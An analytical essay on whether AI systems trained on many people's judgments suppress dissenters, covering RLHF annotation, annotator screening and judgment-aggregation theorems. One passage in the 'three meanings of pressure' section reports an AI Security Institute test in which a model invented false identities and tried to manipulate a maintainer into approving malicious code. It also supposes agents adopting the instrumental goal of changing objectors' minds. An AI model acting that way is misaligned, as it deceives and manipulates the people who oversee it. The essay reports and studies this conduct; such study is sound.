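# Do AI systems that combine many people's values come under pressure to suppress dissent?

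## What counts as suppressing a dissenting source

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of many people. Those people disagree, often about values, but the chatbot still has to give an answer. Courts, committees and electorates face the same difficulty, which philosophers and economists have long studied. An aggregating agent is an AI system that forms one set of judgments or goals from many sources and acts on it. A source is any person, group or dataset whose judgments the system takes in. A dissenting source is one whose judgment on some issue differs from the judgment the system would otherwise adopt. It need not belong to a social minority, and it may side with the majority on other issues. Part of the theory of group decisions suggests that an agent that has to be consistent will give dissenters less than their due. Whether AI systems do this depends partly on what counts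 as suppression.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a doctor may ever lie to a dying patient. Of the people whose judgments trained the model, 70% prefer the answer "never" and 30% prefer "sometimes". The model could always say "never", or it could vary its answers so that some users get "sometimes". In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give a reason to vary the answers: any single answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side. They also describe a model that lists a few typical answers in one reply. Alternatively, the model could give a compromise answer that neither camp much minds, or the developer could build two models, one for each camp. Separate models have drawbacks, since a national government may need one system for everybody, and systems with different goals may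 come into conflict.

### From comparisons to a model's behaviour

The judgments usually reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method of its kind. Developers start with a model that has already learned to continue text. For each of many prompts, the model writes two answers, and an annotator, often a paid crowdworker, picks the better one. When several annotators judge the same pair, someone has to decide how to combine their picks. Many prominent deployments keep only the majority's pick and treat the disagreement as noise, according to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

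Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single number. They adjust it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones people passed over. It can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

They then return to the first model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the first model's probabilities from moving too far from their starting values. The model's policy is the resulting set of probabilities, one for each possible answer to a prompt.

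For the question about the doctor, if the developers keep every pick, the reward model scores "never" somewhat higher than "sometimes", and the gap reflects the 70/30 split. But the gap would be the same if every annotator leaned toward "never" and picked "sometimes" three times in ten. The standard method assumes something close to that. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of one shared truth. If the developers keep only majority picks, they discard the 30%'s picks before training the reward model. In both cases the final step can magnify the gap, because strong optimisation turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability.

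### Outvoted or suppressed

Losing a vote is not suppression. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists the usual reasons for thinking that a majority vote can bind those who lose it: one person, one vote expresses equality, more people live under rules they endorsed, and the process can make the outcome legitimate. Coyne adds that majority rule has a stronger claim to bind the losers when there are many votes on many issues, because they then have other chances to win.

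Some of the AI literature uses "suppression" more loosely. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model trained on the average favours directness, and the paper calls the minority view suppressed. The 40% have a real complaint about the product they get, but if every annotator's pick counted equally, they were outvoted. A definition of suppression that covers every lost vote would apply to all collective decisions, which would make it uninteresting.

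A narrower definition asks whether a source got less influence than its share of the inputs would give it, whether someone removed it from the inputs or the record, or whether someone changed its view. That yields five kinds of suppression. In the case of the doctor they would look like this:

1. Less weight than one's share: 30 annotators in 100 say "sometimes", and the model gives that answer about once in 5,000 replies.
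2. Omission from the record: the dataset stores "never" as the correct label and keeps no trace of the split.
3. Exclusion from the input pool: the developer drops annotators whose picks differ too often from those of its own staff.
4. Loss of influence over time: the 30% win a later vote on a related question, and the system sets the result aside because it clashes with "never".
5. Having one's view changed: staff take the 30% through worked examples until they say "never" as well.

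The figure of one in 5,000 comes from a calculation about RLHF. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out the optimal policy when a population splits over two answers. With a commonly used training setting, if 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, the model gives the majority answer 99.9999% of the time and the minority answer 0.0001%. For a 70/30 split, the same formula gives the minority answer roughly 0.02% of the time, or one in 5,000, if the starting model favored neither answer. This is a theoretical optimum, and real training may stop short of it.

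Majority rule is a good defense of such a policy when a system can act only once, since "sometimes" would have won by the same margin had the numbers been reversed. A chatbot, however, answers the same question for thousands of users and could spread its answers among them, so the share of replies is a fair measure of influence. No one in this pipeline chose winner-takes-all, either. Slocum and colleagues trace the effect to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which controls both closeness to that model and variety in the answers. When they separate the two, proportional answers become possible again. They also concede that some tilt toward the majority helps when disagreement is only error. Raters in their training dataset disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that may be random.

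Omission is easier to document. In the data behind *Hidden Consensus* (2026), annotators could accept more than one response to a prompt, and for 79% of prompts more than one response reached the majority threshold. Keeping only one response would therefore discard others that a majority had accepted, as well as those accepted by a minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three annotators judged whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and argues that a majority label presents a value judgment as a fact. The paper extends this argument to RLHF only as a hypothesis, and notes that with three annotators, a two-to-one split may just mean that one of them misread the post.

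A well-known example of exclusion is OpenAI's screening of annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Coyne reports that OpenAI applied a "soft" rejection to candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. RLHF does not require such a filter, since Anthropic's early work did not screen for agreement and banned only a small number of workers, for very poor data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their reason for removing people differed from OpenAI's: they argue that many annotators answer without holding any opinion, so discarding random answers suppresses no one's view. But the two justifications can be hard to tell apart, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse the power to "correct"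 feedback to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

There is less evidence that annotators changed their views. The InstructGPT researchers answered annotators' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and an earlier team had supplied about 100 example comparisons of its own. Both practices pull annotators' answers toward the designers', but neither shows that anyone changed their mind, since an annotator can follow the designers' guidance while privately thinking it wrong.

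Whether any of this wrongs the 30% depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne separates three roles an annotator can have. An annotator who acts as an extension of the designers tries to answer as they would, and the designers may freely overrule mistaken answers. An annotator who serves as a source of evidence supplies information, which may be about a fact or about what the community thinks. An annotator with authority has a say because the pool represents the public. OpenAI's 75% rule makes good sense for annotators who act as extensions of the designers, but not for those who represent the public. So "suppression" describes what happens to a source's influence, and it takes a further argument to show that the source was owed more influence.

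### Three meanings of pressure

Pressure to suppress dissent can mean that an AI system has no logical alternative. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a logical limit of this kind for groups that combine yes-or-no judgments. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, no procedure can satisfy four conditions, including rational collective judgments and equal treatment of members, for every possible set of individual opinions. The theorem builds on the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting produces inconsistent group judgments even though each member's judgments are consistent. Any three of the four conditions can hold together, so a procedure must give up at least one, but the theorem doesn't require it to suppress dissenters.

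Pressure can also mean a tendency that training produces, such as the drop from 30% to 0.02%. That drop is not logically necessary, and a different training objective would weaken or remove it. Not every such tendency works against dissenters. Halpern and colleagues show that reward learning, under ideal conditions, ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. That rule favours compromise answers that no camp strongly objects to over answers with narrower and more intense support.

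The most worrying kind of pressure is an incentive that the system itself has to suppress dissent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, defines instrumental goals as unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its programmed ones. Reducing dissent might become such a goal for an aggregating agent if objections slow down its task, and the agent might then try to change the objectors' minds. Fourie recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, invented false identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The episode shows that a system can try to change a human verdict that stands in its way, but it is only weak evidence of how aggregating agents treat their sources, because the maintainer had no part in forming the model's values.

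OpenAI's 75% rule is not suppression in any of these senses, because people applied it for their own reasons before the trained model existed. When a model is found to neglect minority views, the cause may be a similar choice of inputs rather than pressure on the model.

### Group agents and AI systems

The idea that consistency might disadvantage dissenters began in work on human organisations. A group agent, in List and Pettit's sense, is an organised group that forms and acts on its own beliefs and goals, as a court or a company does. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Firms and nation states meet these conditions, and List's main argument for taking their agency literally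 is that social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without it. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not meet the conditions. Neither do the strangers in an example from Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, who form a chain on a beach to rescue a drowning child. They act together once, but nothing about their organisation determines what they would do in other circumstances.

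The philosopher Manuel Velasquez disagrees, and Fourie considers his objection the strongest. He holds that actions always originate in individual members and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. The problem of dissent remains even if he is right, because a company with only as-if beliefs still has to sign one contract and give its regulator one answer.

List compares group agents with AI systems because both are goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human, and both can do serious harm for which no one person seems fully responsible. He even suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware. Most of his paper concerns responsibility and rights, but the similarity that bears on dissent is a more technical one, which he mentions only in passing. Both kinds of agent take in and combine inputs from different sources,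 and both must be rational as a whole to function well. He flags this parallel for further study without developing it.

The comparison is limited because annotators, unlike members of a group, don't carry out the agent's decisions. According to Pettit, a group agent exists only because its members knowingly go along with it and play their parts, even if unwillingly. A group whose members refuse to revise their votes may have to dissolve. Annotators can't stop a finished model by refusing to cooperate, and it will run whether or not the 30% approve. Nobody needs the dissenters' cooperation, which makes their position worse in one respect but also removes a motive for suppressing them.

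List points out that people make up a group agent but only help to cause an AI system, and that no impossibility theorem for AI matches the one for groups. A model's judgments also depend on the text it learned from before any annotator saw the model. The theorem for groups therefore applies to an AI system only to the extent that the system's judgments are a function of its sources' judgments.

Pettit describes a hard choice that human groups face between being responsive to individuals and being rational as a collective. A collective is responsive to the degree that its judgment on an issue follows its sources' judgments on that issue. An agent is coherent when its judgments on different questions are consistent. The hypothesis to test is that AI systems face the same choice and stay coherent by discounting dissent. If so, a system that must stay consistent over many linked questions should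 give dissenting sources less influence than it would if each question stood alone. A low share of minority answers does not establish this, because in the calculation by Slocum and colleagues, the minority answer nearly disappears even on a single question, where there is no other answer for it to contradict.

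## Why consistent people can add up to an inconsistent group

The trouble with linked questions first came to notice in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant's conduct breached it, and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, borrow the case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The judges vote like this:

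| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge applies the law correctly. But if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. It interested them because a court can reach opposite results depending on whether it votes on the reasons or on the verdict. It is one case of the discursive dilemma, which can arise in any group. Each judge here is outvoted on a different one of the three questions, so every question has a dissenter, but the court has no dissenting faction.

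List and Pettit's second case is more extreme. The workers in an employee-owned company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
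| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A majority of the workers accepts each reason for the sacrifice, but nobody accepts the sacrifice itself. This can happen because each majority is a different pair of workers, and only someone who accepts every reason will accept the sacrifice. When two reasons each have two-thirds support, at least a third of the group must accept both. With three such reasons, there may be nobody who accepts them all.

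The problem can arise even when the questions aren't divided into reasons and a conclusion. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps. The first believes that the country can afford a deficit, that if it can, education spending should rise, and therefore that education spending should rise. The second agrees that the country can afford a deficit but rejects the other two claims. The third accepts only the "if-then" claim. If the cabinet votes on whether the country can afford a deficit and whether education spending should rise, it accepts the first claim and rejects the second. If it votes instead on the deficit and the "if-then" claim, it accepts both, which implies that education spending should rise. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore reverse the cabinet's position on education spending without changing any minister's mind.

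### The theorem and its proof

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad rule. List and Pettit proved that no other rule of the same general kind does better.

They look for a rule that takes everyone's judgments on a list of propositions and returns the group's judgments. The list contains at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. The group's judgments must meet the same three standards of rationality as its members' judgments. They must be complete, meaning the group accepts each proposition or its negation; consistent, meaning it never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning it also accepts any proposition on the list that follows from those it accepts.

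The rule must also meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people trade their sets of judgments with one another, so nobody's judgments carry special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

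Majority voting meets all three conditions, as do a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and a rule that always sides with the minority. The theorem is that no rule meeting all three can guarantee complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgments. List and Pettit think the first two conditions are hard to dispute and the third, systematicity, is somewhat more controversial.

The proof begins with systematicity, which lets the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on which people support it. Anonymity rules out any dependence on who those people are, so only their number can matter. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or reject both.

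Now take any odd number of people, three or more, with these judgments:

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Persons 4, 6, 8 and so on | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Persons 5, 7, 9 and so on | no | no | no | yes |

Among the first three people, P, Q and "not (P and Q)" each have two supporters. The remaining people form pairs in which one member supports both P and Q and the other supports only "not (P and Q)". The three propositions therefore have equal support however large the group gets, so the group must accept all three or reject all three.

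If the group accepts P, Q and "not (P and Q)", it must also accept "P and Q", because P and Q together imply it. The group then accepts a proposition and its negation. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has also rejected, so the rule fails in this case too. With an even number of people, the same table produces a tie between "P and Q" and its negation, and the group has to accept both or neither.

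The argument never mentions a majority, so raising or lowering the share of votes a proposition needs will not help.

### From impossibility to dictatorship

Dropping anonymity, for example by giving a court's senior judge two votes, gains little. *Judgment aggregation* (List 2012), an introduction to the field, reports that in 2006 Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees dropped anonymity, kept the other conditions, and found that only dictatorships met them all. A dictatorship here is a rule under which one fixed person's judgments always become the group's.

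Other theorists weakened systematicity to independence. Under independence, the group's judgment on a proposition still depends only on individual judgments about that proposition, but the standard for acceptance can vary between propositions. For a narrower class of problems, they still found that only dictatorships and constant rules met the conditions. A constant rule returns the same judgments regardless of what anyone believes.

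The severity of the problem depends on the agenda, the set of propositions the group must judge. The problem arises when the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but would be consistent if any one were dropped. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" form such a set. For such an agenda, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity is a dictatorship, as long as an extra supporter can never turn acceptance into rejection.

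When independence replaces systematicity, dictatorship follows only if the propositions are more tightly connected and the rule respects unanimous judgments. A chain of implications must lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, where each step may use further propositions on the agenda. The contract case does not meet this condition because no such chain leads from a "no" to a "yes". A court could adopt the rule of accepting each of the three claims only when all its judges do. It would then treat the judges equally, decide each question separately and never contradict itself, though any one judge could block a finding of liability.

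Rankings do have the tighter connections, which links these results to Arrow's theorem, the best-known theorem about voting. Suppose one voter prefers x to y to z, a second prefers y to z to x, and a third prefers z to x to y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, a cycle the Marquis de Condorcet found in the 18th century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. If a rule for three or more options always yields a coherent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, then it is a dictatorship, in which the group always prefers whatever one particular person prefers.

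In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compared the theorem from their first paper with Arrow's and found that neither followed from the other in any straightforward way. Later theorems connected the two results. A ranking is a set of judgments if "x is preferable to y" counts as a proposition and a cycle counts as an inconsistency. List explains that Arrow's theorem for strict preferences is then a special case of the dictatorship theorem that relies on independence.

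Dietrich proved that, for almost any agenda, even one with only two unrelated propositions, the group's judgments must either always match one person's or never change. But his theorem assumes a stronger form of independence, under which the group must also judge every complete combination of answers separately. Majority voting on two unrelated questions violates this condition, and few people would consider that violation a defect. Dietrich concedes that independence conditions arguably undermine the logical structure of the problem.

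### Whose judgment gives way

Some responsiveness has to give way, but nothing in List and Pettit's proof makes minorities bear the cost.

If anything, logic alone favors dissenters in a discursive dilemma. When the majority judgments contradict one another, the group must abandon at least one of them to be consistent, and on a yes-or-no question that means adopting the minority's answer. The workers could accept all three reasons and give up their pay rise, though none of them wants to. Or they could keep the pay rise and reject one of the reasons, perhaps by declaring that the danger is not serious. Worker 2, the only one who thinks so, would then prevail over the other two. In the contract case, a court that lets the reasons settle the verdict ends up with exactly the views of Judge 3, the only judge who found the defendant liable.

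The dilemma arises only when some people who are in the majority on one question are in the minority on another. Suppose instead that the 70% of annotators who said a doctor may never lie to a dying patient also agreed with one another on every related question. The majority's answers would then be as consistent as any one member's. The other 30% would lose every vote, but because they were outnumbered, not because the group had to be consistent.

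Dictatorship is much closer to suppression, since it leaves only one source with any influence. However, the theorems imply dictatorship only if the designer insists on settling each proposition separately. Designers can choose otherwise, for instance by letting the votes on the reasons decide the conclusion. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, lecture notes for researchers who build artificial agents, warns against reading such theorems as proof that aggregation is impossible. She thinks the difficulty is that too many rules are available, and different rules can give different decisions.

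So how dissenters fare depends on which rule someone picks. A bad choice could still hurt the same people repeatedly, because anonymity excludes rules that single out particular individuals but allows a rule that settles every clash against people who hold a certain combination of views.

### How often the problem arises

A single case of group inconsistency is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, so such cases could be rare. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how likely they are when a conclusion depends on two reasons. A person can accept both reasons, only the first, only the second, or neither. The majority judgments contradict one another when each reason has majority support but fewer than half the people accept both.

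With three people, that requires one person who accepts both reasons, one who accepts only the first and one who accepts only the second, as in the contract case. If the four views are equally likely and people form them independently, this happens in 6 of 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. For larger groups the result depends heavily on how opinion is distributed:

| Chance that a person accepts both / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
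|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 42% | 26% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The second and third rows differ by only two percentage points, but as the group grows further, the probability of a contradiction approaches 100% in one and zero in the other. In a large group, the actual shares are close to the expected ones, so the result depends on whether the share who accept both reasons is just below or just above half.

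List also considers questions with correct answers. Suppose both reasons are true, and each person is right about each one more than half the time but less than about 71% of the time. In a large group, a majority will almost certainly be right about each reason, but fewer than half will be right about both, so a contradiction is nearly certain. If one of the reasons is false, the probability of a contradiction falls towards zero as the group grows. When all the reasons are true, adding more makes a contradiction harder to avoid. With ten, people would need to be right about each one more than about 93% of the time to avoid it. Under a similarly weak assumption about competence, Condorcet's cycles disappear as the group grows, which fits the striking lack of cycles in real elections.

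These figures are based on the assumption that a person's judgment on one reason is independent of their judgment on the next. If the two judgments are closely correlated, contradictions become much rarer. Moral and political opinions are often correlated, so the model may overestimate how often contradictions arise on questions of value.

*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) allows for more realistic patterns. People's underlying opinions can be related in any way, and only the random noise in their votes is independent. Liu and Xia ask how likely a contradiction is under the worst set of opinions the model permits. There is no single base rate, because the probability depends on the agenda, the voting rule and the range of opinion. It can be zero, shrink exponentially with the number of people, shrink more slowly (in proportion to one over the square root of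 the number of people), or not shrink at all. Liu and Xia add that a lack of datasets has held back empirical work, because the classic applications, such as court cases, are infrequent and private.

The evidence from real votes is thin. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters accepted two of three environmental propositions and rejected the third. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination themselves. The result would have been a true discursive dilemma only if some further decision had depended on the combination, or if voters had rejected the combination in a separate vote, but no such vote took place.

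Cohen (2010), in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, counts up to twenty real cases from the US Supreme Court that earlier scholars had found and adds eleven of his own. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a company that had left the coal business in 1965 challenged a 1992 law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought the law was an unconstitutional taking of the company's property, and they made it clear that they saw no merit in its separate due process claim. Justice Kennedy thought the law was not a taking but did violate due process. The other four found nothing wrong with it. The justices therefore thought by five to four that the law was not a taking, and by eight to one that it did not violate due process. Yet they held it unconstitutional by five to four, because Kennedy and the four who saw a taking all voted against the law, though for different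 reasons.

About thirty cases is few for the Court's whole history, but Cohen thinks the conditions for a paradox are common, because a case that seems to raise one question can also raise a less obvious one. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), the stated question was whether taxpayers could sue over certain government spending. Seven justices wanted to keep a precedent that let taxpayers bring such suits, and six thought it covered this case. Yet five ruled that the taxpayers could not sue. Two of those five thought the precedent covered the case but wanted to overturn it, so the case also raised the question of whether to keep the precedent.

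The count may also be low because judges foresee a paradox and avoid it. Cohen mentions an argument by Michael Abramowicz and Maxwell Stearns that the justices' alignment in *Bush v. Gore* reflected a wish to avoid a paradox in so important a case. If they are right, concern for a coherent result affected how some justices voted. That would be closer to pressure on dissent than anything in the theorem, but the evidence is only an interpretation of a single case.

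### Questions that stand alone

A system that answers a single yes-or-no question does not face this problem. The only possible contradiction is between the answer and its negation, and if everyone in the group is consistent, the two can't both win a majority. List and Pettit cite a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for two options that handles every pattern of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally and responds to changes of mind in the right direction. According to List, majority voting also avoids contradiction on any number of questions that have no logical connection to each other.

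The question about the doctor therefore raises no difficulty on its own. The problem appears once a model has to answer connected questions or give its reasons. It might be asked whether a lie would spare dying patients suffering, whether a doctor may lie if the lie would spare them suffering, and whether a doctor may lie. If annotators divided as Dietrich's cabinet did, the majority answers would be yes, yes and no, which are inconsistent. The same could happen if different annotators answered each question, and then no single person could notice the inconsistency.

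Even so, a chatbot could give each of the three majority answers to a different user and contradict itself. A court has to enter one verdict, and lawyers will compare it with the court's stated reasons. A chatbot comes under this pressure only if its developers train it to be consistent across conversations, or if someone relies on several of its answers together.

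## Ways to restore consistency and whom each one overrides

A developer can get consistent answers out of people who disagree, but somebody's judgment has to give way. Suppose 101 annotators judge whether a chatbot's draft answer is accurate, whether it is safe, and whether the chatbot should give it. They all agree that it should give the answer if, and only if, the answer is both accurate and safe. Their views divide like this:

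| Annotators | Accurate? | Safe? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 33 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (68) | yes (68) | no (66) |

This is the same problem as in the contract case, but with more people. List and Pettit look for solutions by relaxing the conditions of their theorem one at a time. They quickly dismiss tolerating open contradictions and ignoring what one's judgments imply, because a group that did either could hardly use its judgments to guide action. Giving some questions priority over others is more promising but has its own complications. The group can also bring its members' views closer together, put someone in charge, or withhold judgment when support is weak.

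### Convergence

Majority judgments on different questions can be consistent with one another even when people disagree a great deal. In the example below, five people judge whether a defendant did something, whether a contract forbade it, whether the defendant is liable, and whether liability requires both the act and a contract forbidding it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
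| Did the act? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Contract forbade it? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Liable? | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Liability requires both? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A and E disagree about everything, but the people can be lined up so that, on each question, everyone who says "yes" is on one side of everyone who says "no". *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) calls this unidimensional alignment and proves that it always makes majority voting consistent. With an odd number of people, the larger side must include the person in the middle, who here is C. The majority therefore agrees with C on every question, and is consistent because C is. With an even number, there are two middle people, and the vote ties wherever they differ.

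C is not a dictator, because someone else would be in the middle if enough people changed their minds. List also shows that, when views line up like this, majority voting is the only rule that treats people equally, treats questions alike and leaves a question undecided only when the vote is tied. Some groups without this alignment still have consistent majorities.

The 101 annotators can't form such a line because three groups would each have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. Each group is alone in one of its views: the 35 in wanting to give the answer, one group of 33 in thinking it unsafe, and the other group of 33 in thinking it inaccurate.

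List and Pettit suggest that discussion might align people's views, though they note doubts about whether it does. A developer could also remove a group of annotators. Without the 33 who think the answer inaccurate, the remaining 68 all call it accurate, and they vote 35 to 33 that it is safe and should be given. The majorities are now consistent, but the decision has changed from withholding the answer to giving it. The excluded annotators lose all their influence, and the 33 who thought the answer unsafe lose the vote on whether to give it, which they had been winning.

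Developers screen annotators for agreement. OpenAI had a 75% rule for InstructGPT, and Coyne reports that its researchers also scored candidates on sample answers to sensitive prompts. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard checks: whether annotators agree with one another and whether they agree with experts. Developers use the second to keep only annotators who often agree with experts.

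Screening annotators does not clearly bring their views into line. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while annotators from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators picked the same summary as the researchers about 73% of the time, with rates ranging from roughly 65% to 85%. Leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons.

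A 75% threshold would not guarantee consistency either. Suppose the designers want to give an answer because they accept seven reasons for it, all of them necessary. Seven annotators each reject a different reason, and so reject the answer too. Each agrees with the designers on six of the eight questions, exactly 75%, so they all pass the filter. Every reason then gets six of the seven votes, but the answer gets none. A filter is certain to ensure consistency only if it leaves the designers' view in the majority on every question, and then the designers have little reason to ask anyone else.

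Developers give data quality as their reason for screening, and none of these sources mentions consistency across questions.

### Authority

A dictatorship is consistent as long as the dictator is, but it leaves the other 100 annotators without influence, even when they are unanimous. List points out in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that the group also loses the accuracy it would gain by pooling judgments. If the annotators are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of the 101 is right about 98% of the time, while a dictator is right only 60% of the time.

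List and Pettit find a limited authority more realistic. Someone might have the power to decide only when majority judgments conflict, and members might be able to appeal. List and Pettit compare this to company directors, who keep the company's positions coherent but may face a shareholder revolt. For the 101 annotators, this person could choose to give the answer, call it unsafe or call it inaccurate, and each choice would override a different majority.

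AI developers often hold this kind of authority themselves. Coyne quotes the InstructGPT researchers saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some teams also select annotators who perform well, for example by often agreeing with the researchers, as "super raters". Super raters have this authority only if their judgments count for more than other people's.

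Constitutional AI replaces the annotators with a language model, which compares answers using principles written by the designers. The designers control the principles, but how the model applies them also depends on the text it was trained on. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group of outsiders, which may be chosen to be representative, selects the principles. This moves authority out of the company, but the outsiders may also disagree, and their conflicting values then have to be reconciled.

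Coyne mainly worries that a company might hide such arrangements. It could advertise its model as reflecting the judgment of experts or the public while its own staff kept most of the control. People who had little say would then seem partly responsible for harmful answers.

### Silence without special support

A group can also refuse to take a position unless enough of its members support it. Under List and Pettit's exact threshold, a group facing k questions (counting a proposition and its negation as one) should accept a judgment only when more than (k−1)/k of its members do.

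With three questions, the threshold is two-thirds. If the group accepts three judgments, each with more than two-thirds support, then fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so the three minorities together can't include everyone. At least one member therefore accepts all three judgments, and since that member is consistent, the three judgments are too.

In the contract case, two judges out of three is not more than two-thirds, so the court could not reach any judgment. Of the 101 annotators, 68 (67.3%) find the answer accurate and 68 find it safe, so both judgments pass. Only 66 (65.3%) want to withhold the answer, so the group takes no position on whether to give it. These judgments don't contradict each other, but the group accepts that the answer is accurate and safe without accepting the conclusion that it should be given. If the group added a rule that it accepts whatever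 follows from its judgments, it would have to give the answer, which only 35 of the 101 want.

The threshold also rises with the number of linked questions. If 70% of annotators think a doctor may never lie to a dying patient, that view passes with three questions but fails with four, because the threshold is then 75%. With 100 questions, the threshold is 99%. List and Pettit expect that in most situations a group that needed this much agreement couldn't get anything done.

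This rule overrides majorities that fall short of the threshold. Dissenters gain, since a third of the group can block any judgment when there are three questions. For an AI system, though, a lot depends on what it does when no judgment reaches the threshold. A developer could train a chatbot to say that people disagree or to decline to take a side. If the developer instead removed from the training data every comparison that lacked strong agreement, the chatbot would still answer the question, but based on its earlier training. The dataset would also contain no record of the disagreement.

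### The return of the few

Some theorists, including the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, blamed the impossibility results on completeness, the requirement that a group answer every question. Gärdenfors called it a "strong and unnatural assumption." In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List (2006) asked what becomes possible if a group may leave any number of questions unanswered but must still accept whatever follows from the judgments it does accept.

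They found that, for questions connected like the annotators' three, the rule must be an oligarchy if it still meets universal domain and systematicity and adopts the members' views whenever they all agree on everything. In an oligarchy, the group accepts a judgment exactly when everyone in a fixed set of people, the oligarchs, accepts it.

The annotators' case shows where the oligarchs come from. Call a set of people decisive if the group accepts whatever exactly those people accept. Suppose the people who find the answer accurate form one decisive set, and those who find it safe form another. The group then accepts both judgments, so it must also accept that the chatbot should give the answer. Only the people in both sets accept that conclusion, so the overlap must be decisive too. Repeating this reasoning with every other decisive set leaves a smallest one, which can't be empty because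 the group would then accept something that everyone rejects. As long as extra supporters never count against a judgment, the members of this smallest set are the oligarchs.

Each oligarch can veto any judgment, and no one else has any influence. If the rule must also treat people equally, everyone has to be an oligarch, and the group can accept only unanimous judgments. If the group must answer every question, there can be only one oligarch, a dictator. Letting individuals stay silent on some questions doesn't solve the problem.

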